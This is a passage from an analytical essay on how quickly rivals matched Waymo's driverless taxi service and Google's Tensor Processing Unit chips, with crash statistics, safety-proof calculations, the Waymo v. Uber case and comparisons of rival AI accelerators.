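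Kothari also compares Tesla's ten million miles with Waymo's first ten million autonomous miles, which took ten years. But Waymo drove nearly all of those with a safety driver at the wheel. Waymo's driverless miles grew from 7.14 million to 22.2 million in eight months. Tesla's growth at this stage is therefore faster than Waymo's was, but by much less than Kothari's comparison implies.

### Counting crashes

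Miles driven measure the size of a service, but a reckless company could accumulate them quickly, so a fair comparison with Waymo should also include safety. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million rider-only miles, over 271.3 million miles to June 2026, compared with a benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets.

Tesla published its first Robotaxi safety report on 22 October. A brief summary, DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), reports no injuries and no airbag deployments in 3.1 million miles (4.99 million kilometres), compared with an expected nine injury crashes for human drivers over the same distance. That is good evidence that Tesla's cars are safer than human drivers, but it can't show whether they are as safe as Waymo's. At Waymo's rate, about two injury crashes would be expected in 3.1 million miles, with a one in eight chance of none. Even a service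 with a crash rate 50% higher than Waymo's would have about a one in 23 chance of none. The companies may also define an injury crash differently, and they drive on different streets. Tesla may already have matched Waymo's injury crash rate, but it will take tens of millions more miles to tell.

### Fleets and cities in late 2026

In June 2026, Waymo had about 3,500 vehicles in 11 cities, and Axios ranked it first in a robotaxi index, followed by Apollo Go, Pony.ai, WeRide and Tesla. By November, Waymo had 13 operating areas. Robotaxi Tracker counted more than 1,300 Tesla vehicles in early December, most of them in Texas and Florida. Some of them may still carry human monitors. Tesla planned to start carrying passengers in Miami on 10 December in its Cybercab, a two-seat car without a steering wheel or pedals.

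Waymo's growth had slowed. Its total passed 220.6 million miles at the end of March, and an earlier safety update covered 170 million. If that update ran to the end of December 2025, as the quarterly schedule implies, Waymo drove roughly 50 million miles in each of the first two quarters of 2026. In California, it then had a slow summer and a record September, with 1.53 million rides, or about 357,000 a week. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles in the state without a passenger. Mileage therefore overstates how much travel Waymo provides. It may overstate Tesla's as well, but Tesla does not publish comparable ride figures.

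In November Waymo lost part of what it had achieved when California barred its driverless cars from freeways. On the 5th, three of its cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day another tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles imposed the ban on the 11th, calling the cars an imminent hazard to public safety because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Waymo suspended freeway rides the same day everywhere it offered them, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026).

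The freeway suspension affects five of Waymo's 13 operating areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo still carries passengers on city streets and is testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. California will keep its ban until the company shows it has corrected the fault.

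## Driverless taxis: what held rivals back

Waymo had already driven more than 270 million driverless miles when three of its cars drove into a freeway construction zone in November 2026. Rare situations are the main reason a car that does well in a demonstration may be far from ready to carry the public without a human driver.

Suppose a car has an injury crash once every 10,000 miles. It has a 99.8 per cent chance of completing a 20-mile demonstration without one, and an 82 per cent chance of completing a hundred. But 1,000 of these cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would average ten injury crashes daily. Human drivers on the streets where Waymo operates have one about every 265,000 miles, so the car could complete all hundred demonstrations without an injury crash and still have them about 26 times as often as human drivers do.

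Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Waymo's own mistakes mostly involved stopping in a bad place or for too long. In October 2025 a routing error sent a car that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 in San Francisco, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. A driver steering around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

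The right response to one rare event can be wrong for another. In San Francisco in 2023, a vehicle struck a woman and threw her in front of a Cruise car, which braked, but she ended up underneath it. The Cruise car should have stayed where it was, but it pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. Two years later, a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, got out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes when it should have moved.

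### How many miles would prove a car safe

Ideally, a developer would prove that its car is safe before removing the driver. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how much driving that would take. If the death rate is *F* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *F*)^*n*, which is very close to *e*^(−*nF*). To have confidence *C* that the true rate is no worse than *F*, the developer needs so many miles without a death that a car with rate *F* would have only a 1 − *C* chance of managing it. Solving for *n* gives:

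*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *F*

American drivers have 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its driverless cars are no worse, a developer would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to do this. If the cars' death rate were similar to that of human drivers, measuring it to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

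Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026 are just short of the target and would give 94.8 per cent confidence if there had been no deaths. But Understanding AI also reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind as it pulled off the road to park, landed in front of another car and died in hospital. The formula does not take fault into account. If it is extended to allow for deaths, a fleet needs about 435 million miles with one death and about 578 million with two. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man died in Dallas in August 2026, after the period covered by Waymo's total, when a car hit him and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane.

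Comparing the number of fatal crashes that involve a Waymo with the national rate of deaths per mile is somewhat unfair to Waymo. The company gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then collide. There has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles, and the comparison mixes these two kinds of rate. The benchmark also depends on the place. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that on surface streets, meaning roads other than freeways, drivers in Memphis are in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as drivers in Boston. To test whether its cars are in fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers, a company operating only in Boston would need about three times as many miles as the national average for such streets implies. Waymo does not yet claim a lower death rate than human drivers, because it has too few miles to test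 for one.

Less severe crashes are more common, so getting an answer takes proportionally fewer miles. The table applies the formula to four outcomes, using the national rate for deaths and Waymo's benchmarks for human drivers on comparable streets for the other three.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles without one for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |
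| Crash with a serious injury or worse | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Crash in which any airbag deploys | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |

A real fleet needs more miles than this because it has some crashes, but Waymo's evidence arrived in roughly this order. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a result that Waymo's researchers reported after 7.1 million miles, which was 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) contains their first statistical conclusions about airbag deployments and serious injuries, drawn at 56.7 million miles.

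Waymo removed the driver before it had this evidence. It opened its driverless service to the public in 2020 and had driven only 7.1 million driverless miles three years later. Kalra and Paddock had concluded that developers would need other ways to show that their cars were safe, and Waymo used several, including simulation, closed courses and a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. In one study, it reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the drivers with its software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent of them when it replaced the other driver.

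The RAND calculation explains why nobody could prove a driverless car safe in advance, but not why Waymo's rivals were late, because neither Waymo nor its rivals ever had to provide such proof.

### What Waymo's safety studies show

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, report Waymo's latest peer-reviewed results, which cover 127 million driverless miles to September 2025. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with an injury (95 per cent confidence interval 77 to 88), 86 per cent fewer with an airbag deployment (80 to 93) and 90 per cent fewer with a serious or fatal injury (78 to 100).

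Earlier comparisons did not adjust for the time of day, which matters because the share of Waymo's driving done overnight is four times the average human driver's. Between midnight and 4 a.m. at weekends, human crash rates are roughly three to six times the overall average. Human drivers who drove at the same times and in the same places as Waymo would have crash rates 1.4 to 1.7 times those of drivers in general. The new study compares Waymo with this riskier group. By Waymo's count, its cars had 359 fewer injury crashes than such drivers would have had, and the hours between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. account for 189 of that difference.

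These are Waymo's own studies, but outside researchers have reached a similar conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024, keeping only those that a person would typically report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer such crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. In San Francisco they had only 35 per cent fewer crashes, and in Austin their crash rate was 4 per cent higher than the human rate, though on little data. The researchers had to rely on Waymo for the mileage and on their own judgement of which crashes a person would report.

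Neither the 127-million-mile study nor Waymo's public safety figures compare performance on freeways, where the November 2026 errors happened, so an excellent record on city streets would not show that Waymo is ready for freeway construction zones.

Rivals do not publish enough data to show that they match Waymo's safety record. American law requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven, and IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any company except Waymo. The Chinese government does not release crash data. Outsiders can date most rivals' first driverless rides but cannot tell when, or whether, those companies became as safe as Waymo.

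### Equipment, maps, depots and permits

An obstacle can explain why rivals lagged behind Waymo only if it delayed them more than it delayed Waymo. By that standard, several of the best-known obstacles explain less of the lag than they seem to.

Waymo designed its cars' *lidar*, sensors that measure distance with laser pulses. Its sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* cites a company figure of less than $20,000 per vehicle for the hardware. At that price, equipping 3,500 cars, about the size of Waymo's fleet in June 2026, would cost less than $70 million. Any large carmaker could afford that, so the price of a finished sensor set isn't much of a barrier, though developing one takes years of engineering.

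Waymo also makes a detailed map of each city before it carries passengers there. The stored map lets the car's computers mainly process what has changed, such as a temporary stop sign. A rival that uses such maps also has to make one for every city, so mapping should slow its expansion more than its first trip.

Simulation may be harder to copy. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that replaying recorded traffic is not enough, because the recorded cars don't react if the simulated car swerves. Waymo instead uses *closed-loop* simulation, in which the other cars do react. A rival can write such software without a fleet, but it needs road data to check whether its simulated drivers behave like real ones. Waymo collects that data over millions of miles a week and uses a separate AI system to pick out bad driving for its engineers to fix.

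A driverless fleet also depends on people. When a Waymo car meets something confusing, it can request information from a remote human agent, and Waymo credits this arrangement with helping it expand safely. People also have to collect stranded cars. Early in 2026 a Waymo reached the edge of its permitted area in Miami, stopped across a highway on-ramp and stayed there for 45 minutes until a tow truck arrived. A whole fleet can also fail at once, which a demonstration with one car would not reveal. In April 2026 Baidu's cars stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, in what appeared to be a shutdown of the service.

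Even Waymo, the leader, needs time to arrange depots and staff. CleanTechnica quotes Waymo's plan to invest in facilities in Toronto now and carry its first passengers there in 2028.

Permits are also slow, but in California, at least, they held up Waymo, the leader, more than Cruise, its main follower. Waymo lists four approvals in a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission. The first came in July 2019, and the last, in August 2023, completed its permission for a driverless taxi service. Cruise, under the same regulator, was charging for driverless rides in San Francisco by June 2022, more than a year earlier.

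Money probably did more to separate Google from its rivals. Google spent $1.1 billion on the project from 2009 to 2015, years before it had a driverless service to sell, and its parent company kept funding it afterwards. A rival needed an owner willing to lose money for about a decade without knowing whether the technology would work. Several well-funded rivals had such an owner only for a while.

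### Waymo v. Uber

Uber tried to avoid some of this work by buying a company. Anthony Levandowski had led Google's autonomous vehicle efforts since 2011, according to KQED. He left and founded Otto, which Uber bought six months later for $680 million, more than half of what Google had spent on its whole project by 2015. Uber put him in charge of its own self-driving team. IPWatchdog's *Uber settles trade secret case with Waymo for $245 million* (2018) reports that Waymo then discovered he had downloaded more than 14,000 confidential files, including lidar designs, just before he left.

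Waymo sued Uber in February 2017. The trial began a year later and ended within a week, when Uber agreed to give Waymo about $245 million in Uber shares and not to use Waymo's technology. Uber's chief executive said he did not believe that any trade secrets had reached the company. According to IndustryWeek, four days of testimony had shown how hard it would be to prove that they had.

As part of the settlement, the companies hired an independent expert to examine Uber's software. In November 2019 Uber disclosed that the expert had made final "adverse findings" about some of the software's functions. Silicon UK's *Uber Still Using Waymo Technology* quotes the filing, in which Uber expected to pay a licence fee or make design changes that could delay its vehicles. 9to5Google (2019) pointed out that these findings concerned driving software, whereas the trial and Levandowski's criminal indictment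 in August 2019 had concerned lidar. In 2020 Levandowski pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft.

Uber had a senior engineer from the leading project, plenty of money and, by the expert's account, some software functions that overlapped with Waymo's. Yet Gadgets 360 described it in 2019 as racing to catch up, and Uber never carried public passengers without a driver. The people who copied the TEA laser needed only one colleague who had already built it, but one person can understand a laser completely. Even the head of a self-driving project knows only part of how its maps, software, sensors and operations fit together.

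The case is weaker evidence than it looks because a lawsuit soon disrupted Uber's use of what it had bought. Waymo sued about six months after the purchase, and Uber fired Levandowski that May. Nobody established in court which files, if any, Uber's engineers had used. The case shows that hiring a key engineer did not produce a driverless taxi within a year or so and could lead to an expensive lawsuit, but not what a rival could have done with the same people and files if free to use them for five years.

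### Why Uber, Argo AI and Cruise gave up

Uber's programme had a grave technical failure in March 2018, a month after the settlement, when one of its test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was at the wheel but did not stop the car in time. Arizona suspended Uber's testing, but Uber resumed tests in Pittsburgh that December. The crash set the programme back, but the immediate reason Uber gave it up two years later was that the company was losing money heavily during the pandemic. It transferred the division to the start-up Aurora, along with a $400 million investment.

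Argo AI closed almost entirely because it lost its funding. In May 2022 it began running driverless cars in Miami and Austin, carrying only its own employees. Five months later Ford and Volkswagen withdrew their support. Ford said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were a long way off and moved its spending to driver assistance. That was a judgement about when the business would make money, and Argo's cars may have been little worse than those of companies that carried on.

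California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks of the dragging incident, partly because regulators concluded that the company had misrepresented safety information. In 2016, two years before Uber's fatal crash, RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* had warned that a backlash after a crash by immature technology could stop the whole industry. The backlash against Cruise stopped one company, and Waymo kept operating in the same city. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi programme 14 months after the suspension, citing the time and money it would take to expand in an increasingly competitive market.

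It is unclear whether Cruise's cars were worse than Waymo's. IIHS counted 50 Cruise crashes and 89 Waymo crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police, but it could not compare the rates without Cruise's mileage.

Uber, Argo and Cruise each stopped when an owner decided that the remaining work was not worth its cost, so their exits don't show that the companies had found the technology impossible to match. Uber came closest to a technical failure, while Argo and Cruise both had cars driving without anyone at the wheel before they closed.

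### Whether Tesla was trying to copy Waymo

Tesla's lag of more than five years behind Waymo's public service may be a poor measure of how hard Waymo is to copy, because Tesla took a different approach. It sells Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that the owner must supervise, and has tried to improve it until it needs no supervision. The system uses cameras without lidar, and a single neural network turns the images into driving commands. If Tesla had copied Waymo's sensors and maps, it might have had a taxi service in a few cities sooner.

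In August 2026, Waymo argued in its ten lessons that improving driver assistance until it becomes full autonomy is "a false summit", because a system matures only when it is solely responsible for driving. A human supervisor may compensate for a strange situation without noticing, so the developer never learns that the car would have handled it badly. In *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving*, Electrek interprets the passage as a criticism of Tesla, which Waymo did not name.

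Waymo also argued that cameras alone are not enough for safe driverless operation at scale, and that a single network is too hard to inspect. Its cars have a separate system that checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic law, and can block it. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that a car cannot "hit refresh" (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026).

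Waymo's record is good evidence that its own approach works, but much weaker evidence that another approach can't work, since Waymo has not run a driverless service with cameras alone. Tesla did get from driver assistance to unsupervised cars, which had driven ten million miles by December 2026, and this counts against the strongest reading of the "false summit". But Waymo's claim was about doing this safely, and Tesla has published too little to show whether it has. It redacts most of the important details from its federal crash reports, including the account of what happened.

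The two technical approaches may also be converging. Waymo has replaced many small, specialised programs with a few large models, and uses a version of Google's Gemini to interpret unusual scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand. If general progress in AI keeps making hand-built components obsolete, later entrants can skip some of the work that took Waymo years. This could explain why Tesla grew rapidly after a very late start, but a simpler possible explanation is that Tesla already had factories to build the cars.

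Tesla's different route only partly excuses its lag. Musk predicted in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, so the company wanted the same result as Waymo and expected to reach it much sooner than it did. The lag is a fair measure of how long a rich and determined rival took to reach Waymo's result, though it is of little use for estimating how long Waymo's method takes to copy.

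Companies that used lidar and detailed maps, as Waymo does, are a better guide to how long copying Waymo takes. Cruise lagged it by 16 months and Zoox, which also designed its own vehicle from scratch, by 59. Both companies began before Waymo's demonstration, Cruise in 2013 and Zoox in 2014. They needed about eight and eleven years to reach a public driverless service, compared with almost twelve for Google's project. They trailed Waymo mostly because a driverless taxi takes any company years to build and Waymo had started first.

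## Google's Tensor Processing Units and the chips that followed

In 2013 Google's engineers estimated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, recognising their speech with neural networks would force Google to double its data centres, at great expense. The engineers had been discussing special chips since 2006, but had decided that the few programs able to use them could run almost for free on spare machines. The estimate changed their minds. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google then designed, built and installed its first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) in 15 months.

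The first TPU could only do *inference*, which means running a trained network to answer users. Google bought graphics chips (GPUs) for training, as its rivals did.

### How the first TPU works

Most of the computation in a neural network is weighted sums. An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight and adds the results, so a neuron with 256 inputs needs 256 multiplications and about as many additions. The main part of the TPU is a 256-by-256 grid of small units, each of which can do one multiplication and one addition per tick of the chip's clock.

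Before a calculation starts, the chip loads one weight into each unit. The inputs then enter at the left edge and move across the grid, one unit per clock cycle. When an input reaches a unit, the unit multiplies it by its weight, adds the product to the partial sum arriving from the unit above, and passes the new sum down. The sum that leaves the bottom of a column is the weighted sum for one neuron, so the grid can compute the sums for 256 neurons at once. Each row starts slightly later than the one above it, so that each input reaches a unit at the same time as the partial sum from above.

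Engineers call this a *systolic* design, by analogy with blood pumping through the body. It saves energy because reading a large memory takes much more power than arithmetic, and each input, once read, is used 256 times as it crosses the grid.

The grid has 256 × 256 = 65,536 units. Each does two operations per tick, and the clock ticks 700 million times a second, which gives the chip's peak speed:

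65,536 × 2 × 700,000,000 ≈ 92 trillion operations per second

The chip could fit so many units because it works with 8-bit whole numbers, which are usually precise enough for inference. Multiplying them takes about a sixth of the energy and chip area needed to multiply 16-bit floating-point numbers. The designers also left out most of the circuits that help a general-purpose processor handle varied programs.

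Most networks ran far below the peak because the chip could read only 34 billion bytes of weights a second from its memory. For one important network, the TPU processed 200 requests together, so it used each one-byte weight 200 times, with one multiplication and one addition each time. This limited the network to 34 billion × 200 × 2 = 13.6 trillion operations a second, regardless of the grid's size, and Google measured 12.3 trillion. Six networks that represented nearly all of the TPU's work averaged 21.4 trillion, less than a quarter of the peak.

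### How much faster it was

Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with two chips that Google was running in the same data centres in 2015, Intel's Haswell processor and Nvidia's K80 graphics chip. On an average weighted by how much Google used each network, the TPU was 29 times as fast as the Haswell and 15 times as fast as the K80. Its advantage over the K80 ranged from none on one network to 60 times on another. A server with TPUs did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as one with K80s.

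Part of the K80's problem was that Google's services had to answer within a few milliseconds. Graphics chips are most efficient when they process many requests at once, but a user would have to wait for the other requests to arrive. On one neural network, the time limit held the K80 to 37 per cent of its best speed and the TPU to 80 per cent.

The comparison somewhat favored the TPU. Google ran the Haswell with more precise numbers than the TPU used, and the Haswell became about 3.5 times as fast on the one network Google converted to 8 bits. Nvidia also soon had a better chip than the K80. Nvidia's P40, released in 2016, had a peak of 47 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about half of the TPU's. But the P40 was rated at 250 watts and the TPU at 75, so the P40 offered less than a sixth of the TPU's peak speed per watt.

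### From one chip to 4,096

Google announced the TPU on 18 May 2016, about a year after it had started using the chip (Jouppi, 2016, *Google supercharges machine learning tasks with TPU custom chip*). Two days later, Ho (2016) noted in *Google's Tensor Processing Unit* that Google was keeping the architecture to itself. Rivals knew that such a chip worked, but they had to wait for the method until Google released the detailed study on 5 April 2017 (Jouppi, 2017, *Quantifying the performance of the TPU, our first machine learning chip*).

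The second generation, TPU v2, followed in 2017 and was the first TPU that could train neural networks. During training, many chips work on one model and constantly exchange results, so the connections between them can limit speed as much as the chips themselves. Google could link 256 TPU v2 chips, 1,024 TPU v3 chips in 2018 and 4,096 TPU v4 chips in 2020.

A machine of that size has a reliability problem, because one failure can interrupt the whole calculation. Every four TPU v4 chips share an ordinary host computer, so 4,096 chips need 1,024 hosts. Assuming failures are independent, even if each host works 99.9 per cent of the time, all 1,024 will be working at once only 36 per cent of the time (0.999^1,024). If each host works 99 per cent of the time, all of them will almost never be working at once.

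*TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) explains how Google got around this with *optical circuit switches*, boxes in which tiny mirrors direct light from one fibre to another. Each rack contains 64 chips wired together as a 4 × 4 × 4 cube, with 16 optical links on each of its six faces, or 96 in total. Each link shares a switch with the matching link on the opposite face, so a full system of 64 racks needs 48 switches. When a rack fails, the mirrors can move within milliseconds to connect a working one instead.

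The mirrors also let Google use each rack as soon as it was installed, whereas a TPU v3 system could not be used until all 1,024 chips and their cables were in place. The optical equipment makes up less than 5 per cent of the system's cost. Other groups had proposed similar networks, but only as designs or small prototypes. The TPU v4 paper thanks Google's optics team for continuing after other organisations gave up.

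Google published this account three years after it began using TPU v4, so a rival that waited for the paper would have started copying the switches three years late. Google's engineers usually write a detailed paper only once a system is in everyday use, and they say they might have to publish much earlier if Google sold its chips.

### When other companies had their own chips

Companies often announce a chip long before it gets much use, so the table separates the announcement from three later steps. "Leading model" means a language model near the largest or most capable of its time. The dates under "Offered to outsiders" cover both rentals and sales.

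| Company | First announced | In internal use | Used to train a leading model | Offered to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | May 2016 | 2015 | October 2018 (BERT) | Rented from February 2018, sold from 2026 |
| Huawei | October 2018 | 2019 | April 2021 (PanGu-α) | Sold from August 2019 |
| Amazon | November 2018 | by November 2020 | by October 2025 (Anthropic's Claude) | Rented from December 2019, sales planned for 2027 |
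| Meta | May 2023 | by April 2024 | No known case | No known case |
| Microsoft | November 2023 | 2024 | No known case | Through its Azure cloud services |
| OpenAI | June 2026 | planned for late 2026 | Not designed for training | Microsoft expected to buy some |

Microsoft's date is misleading because the company had another kind of accelerator much earlier. In 2015, the year Google installed the TPU, Microsoft installed Catapult, a system of reprogrammable chips that could run neural networks. Google had also started with such chips but abandoned them as too slow. Catapult had 3,926 multiplying units running at 200 million cycles per second, so by the same calculation as above, its peak was about 1.6 trillion operations per second, less than a fiftieth of the TPU's. Microsoft announced Maia, its first custom-made AI chip, eight years after installing Catapult.

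Microsoft's Maia is still mainly for inference. *Maia 200*, by Xu, Ranjan and Hoefler, presents the second version as an inference chip, and *Deep dive into Azure Maia 300 architecture*, by Borkar and Dighe, introduced the next in October 2026. InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026) reports that Maia will become the main inference system for Microsoft's own products from 2027, though engineers have questioned the announcement's headline efficiency figure.

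Amazon announced its Inferentia series of AI chips, for inference, in 2018 and its Trainium series, for training, in December 2020. Customers could rent Trainium chips starting in October 2022. By October 2025, the AI developer Anthropic was using a cluster of several hundred thousand second-generation Trainium chips to build and run its Claude models. Anthropic also uses other companies' chips, so Claude's quality is not a measure of Trainium alone.

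Huawei was the quickest to train a very large model on its own chips. It used 2,048 Ascend 910 chips to train PanGu-α, a Chinese language model with 200 billion parameters. PanGu-α was slightly larger than GPT-3 but was trained on far less text. Meta's early chips were for choosing which posts and advertisements to show, a huge job at Meta but quite different from training a language model.

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is the newest. OpenAI announced it with the chip company Broadcom on 24 June 2026 and reported nine months from design to production. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, date the beginning of design work to mid-2024, when OpenAI was first hiring the team. The nine months must therefore cover only part of the project. If the first systems enter use at the end of 2026 as planned, OpenAI will have taken about two and a half years, twice as long as Google took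 with the first TPU. (Modern chips are much more complicated, and OpenAI had to compete with much better alternatives.)

### Whether the lag was really long

Nvidia matched the central idea of the TPU within a year of the TPU's announcement. On 10 May 2017, it announced the V100, a graphics chip with "tensor cores", small units that multiply 4-by-4 matrices. The V100 could also train networks, and Nvidia announced it a week before Google announced its first training chip, TPU v2.

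Nvidia probably did not learn the idea from Google's paper, which had come out only five weeks earlier. Google estimates that designing, building and deploying a new AI supercomputer takes two years or more. Systolic designs were already public, and the 2017 paper cites work on them from 1980. Engineers had also been building special chips for neural networks for at least 25 years. Google's contribution was to show that such a chip was worth making on a large scale.

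Whether other companies were slow depends on the milestone.

| Milestone | Google | Rival | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announces a data-centre chip with matrix units | May 2016 | Nvidia, May 2017 | 12 |
| Announces its own chip for training | May 2017 | Huawei, October 2018 | 17 |
| Leading language model trained on its chips | October 2018 | Huawei, April 2021 | 30 |
| Rents out its own training chip | February 2018 | Amazon, October 2022 | 56 |
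| Leading language model trained on its chips | October 2018 | Amazon, by October 2025 | at most 84 |

The lags of four years or more are Amazon's, and Microsoft and Meta are not known to have matched the training milestone. These American companies have lagged for years in training leading models on their own accelerators, but not in the chip's basic design or in the ability to train such models. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100s.

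### What had to be copied besides the chip

The experience of Graphcore, a British company, suggests that matching a TPU's peak arithmetic speed was easier than matching its performance in use. Graphcore made only AI accelerators, so it had a motive to compete. Its chip reached production in 2021 with a peak speed only about 10 per cent below TPU v4's. Yet Google's engineers found from public benchmark results that TPU v4 was 4.3 to 4.5 times as fast in systems of similar size. Graphcore's largest entry had 256 chips, while Google's had 4,096. Google chose the comparison, but Graphcore had submitted its own results to the benchmark.

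A rival needs a *compiler* as well as a chip. This is the software that translates a model into instructions for the hardware. Google's slides for a talk on the first TPU, *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, list inventing the compiler among the jobs done in those 15 months. The software was far from finished when the chip went into use. Engineers spent the next 18 months on a better way to allocate the chip's main on-chip memory, which reduced the amount the largest network needed from the full 24 megabytes to 14.

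The speed of a system with thousands of chips also depends on how a model is divided among them. Google used a program to search for good arrangements on 512 TPU v4 chips. For a model like GPT-3, it found an arrangement 20 per cent faster than an expert's choice. For another large language model, it found one 2.3 times as fast as a novice's choice. A rival with identical hardware but little experience could therefore lose more speed than Google gained by moving from TPU v3 to v4, which made each chip about 2.1 times as fast.

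Software is a further obstacle when a chip is meant for outside developers. Google's teams wrote their models in TensorFlow, Google software that could run them on TPUs, so switching was fairly easy. Most outside developers had written theirs for Nvidia's software, CUDA, so a rival's chip had to be good enough to justify switching.

A company can buy the network, memory and manufacturing, but not always quickly. Google estimated that if it had linked TPU v4 chips with InfiniBand, the standard equipment that Nvidia's customers used, some exchanges of data would have taken up to 2.4 times as long, though total training speed would have fallen by perhaps only 10 per cent. Modern accelerators also need stacks of very fast memory that only three companies make in large quantities. Google's seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, has 192 gigabytes of it, compared with 32 for TPU v4.

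The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all the leading chips, and its advanced production lines have limited capacity. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* reports that OpenAI developed its Jalapeño chip jointly with Broadcom and has it made on TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Broadcom has also long helped Google with TPUs, so OpenAI could hire some of the same expertise. In September 2020, American export rules stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips. Huawei had a working design by then but had to find a less advanced manufacturer.

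A company also needs enough work to keep its chips busy. By 2016, more than 100 teams at Google were using machine learning. These complementary assets, in Teece's term, protected Google if it guessed wrong about which models its chips would run. In July 2016, recurrent networks, which process text one step at a time, made up 29 per cent of the TPU's work, and transformers, the design behind today's language models, did not yet exist. By October 2022, recurrent networks made up 2 per cent of the work on TPU v4 and transformers 57 per cent. By then, a chip specialised for the models of 2016 would have been nearly useless, and a company with only one product to run on it would have lost its investment.

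### What former Google engineers could bring

OpenAI's hardware chief, Richard Ho, used to be a leader of Google's TPU programme and co-wrote the 2017 paper. TBPN Digest's *OpenAI signs $10B chip deal with Broadcom* (2025), a brief news summary, describes a team of 40 under him.

Jalapeño's results are impressive for a first attempt. Shan and colleagues, who tested it in OpenAI's laboratory, rate it above Nvidia's Blackwell, and Broadcom's chief executive told Fortune (2026) that it was as good as Blackwell or Google's TPUs at running language models. Broadcom helped make the chip, so the outside test is better evidence. Nvidia was also about to replace Blackwell with its next generation, Rubin, which Jalapeño may not beat.

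Jonathan Ross, who also co-wrote the 2017 paper, founded the chip company Groq in 2016, and it too ended up specialising in inference. The two cases suggest that a few experienced TPU engineers can get a rival to a competitive inference chip. Training leading models on thousands of chips also requires much that an engineer cannot bring along, such as a mature compiler and network. Neither company set out to build a training system like Google's, so these cases don't show how long that would have taken them.

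### Whether rivals had reason to hurry

Most rivals could buy Nvidia's chips. TPU v4 and Nvidia's A100 both came into use in 2020. In systems of about 4,100 chips, TPU v4 was 15 per cent faster than the A100 on one standard training test and 67 per cent faster on another. In smaller systems, the A100s used 1.3 to 1.9 times as much power. These savings in time and power are substantial for a company that trains models all day, but a company using A100s could train the same models and start as soon as Nvidia delivered the chips.

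Designing a chip is worthwhile only for a company that needs a great many of them. If one generation cost $500 million for design, software and staff, and each chip saved the company $5,000 compared with buying from Nvidia, the company would break even at 100,000 chips. The development cost per chip would be $50,000 if it made 10,000 chips, ten times the saving, but only $250 if it made two million.

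Google was one of the few companies that needed 100,000 AI chips in 2020, because it already used neural networks in search, advertising and translation. By comparison, the supercomputer that Microsoft built for OpenAI that year had 10,000 GPUs. Google eventually installed "dozens" of TPU v4 supercomputers, and two dozen full-sized ones would contain about 98,000 chips. Over 90 per cent of its training ran on TPUs.

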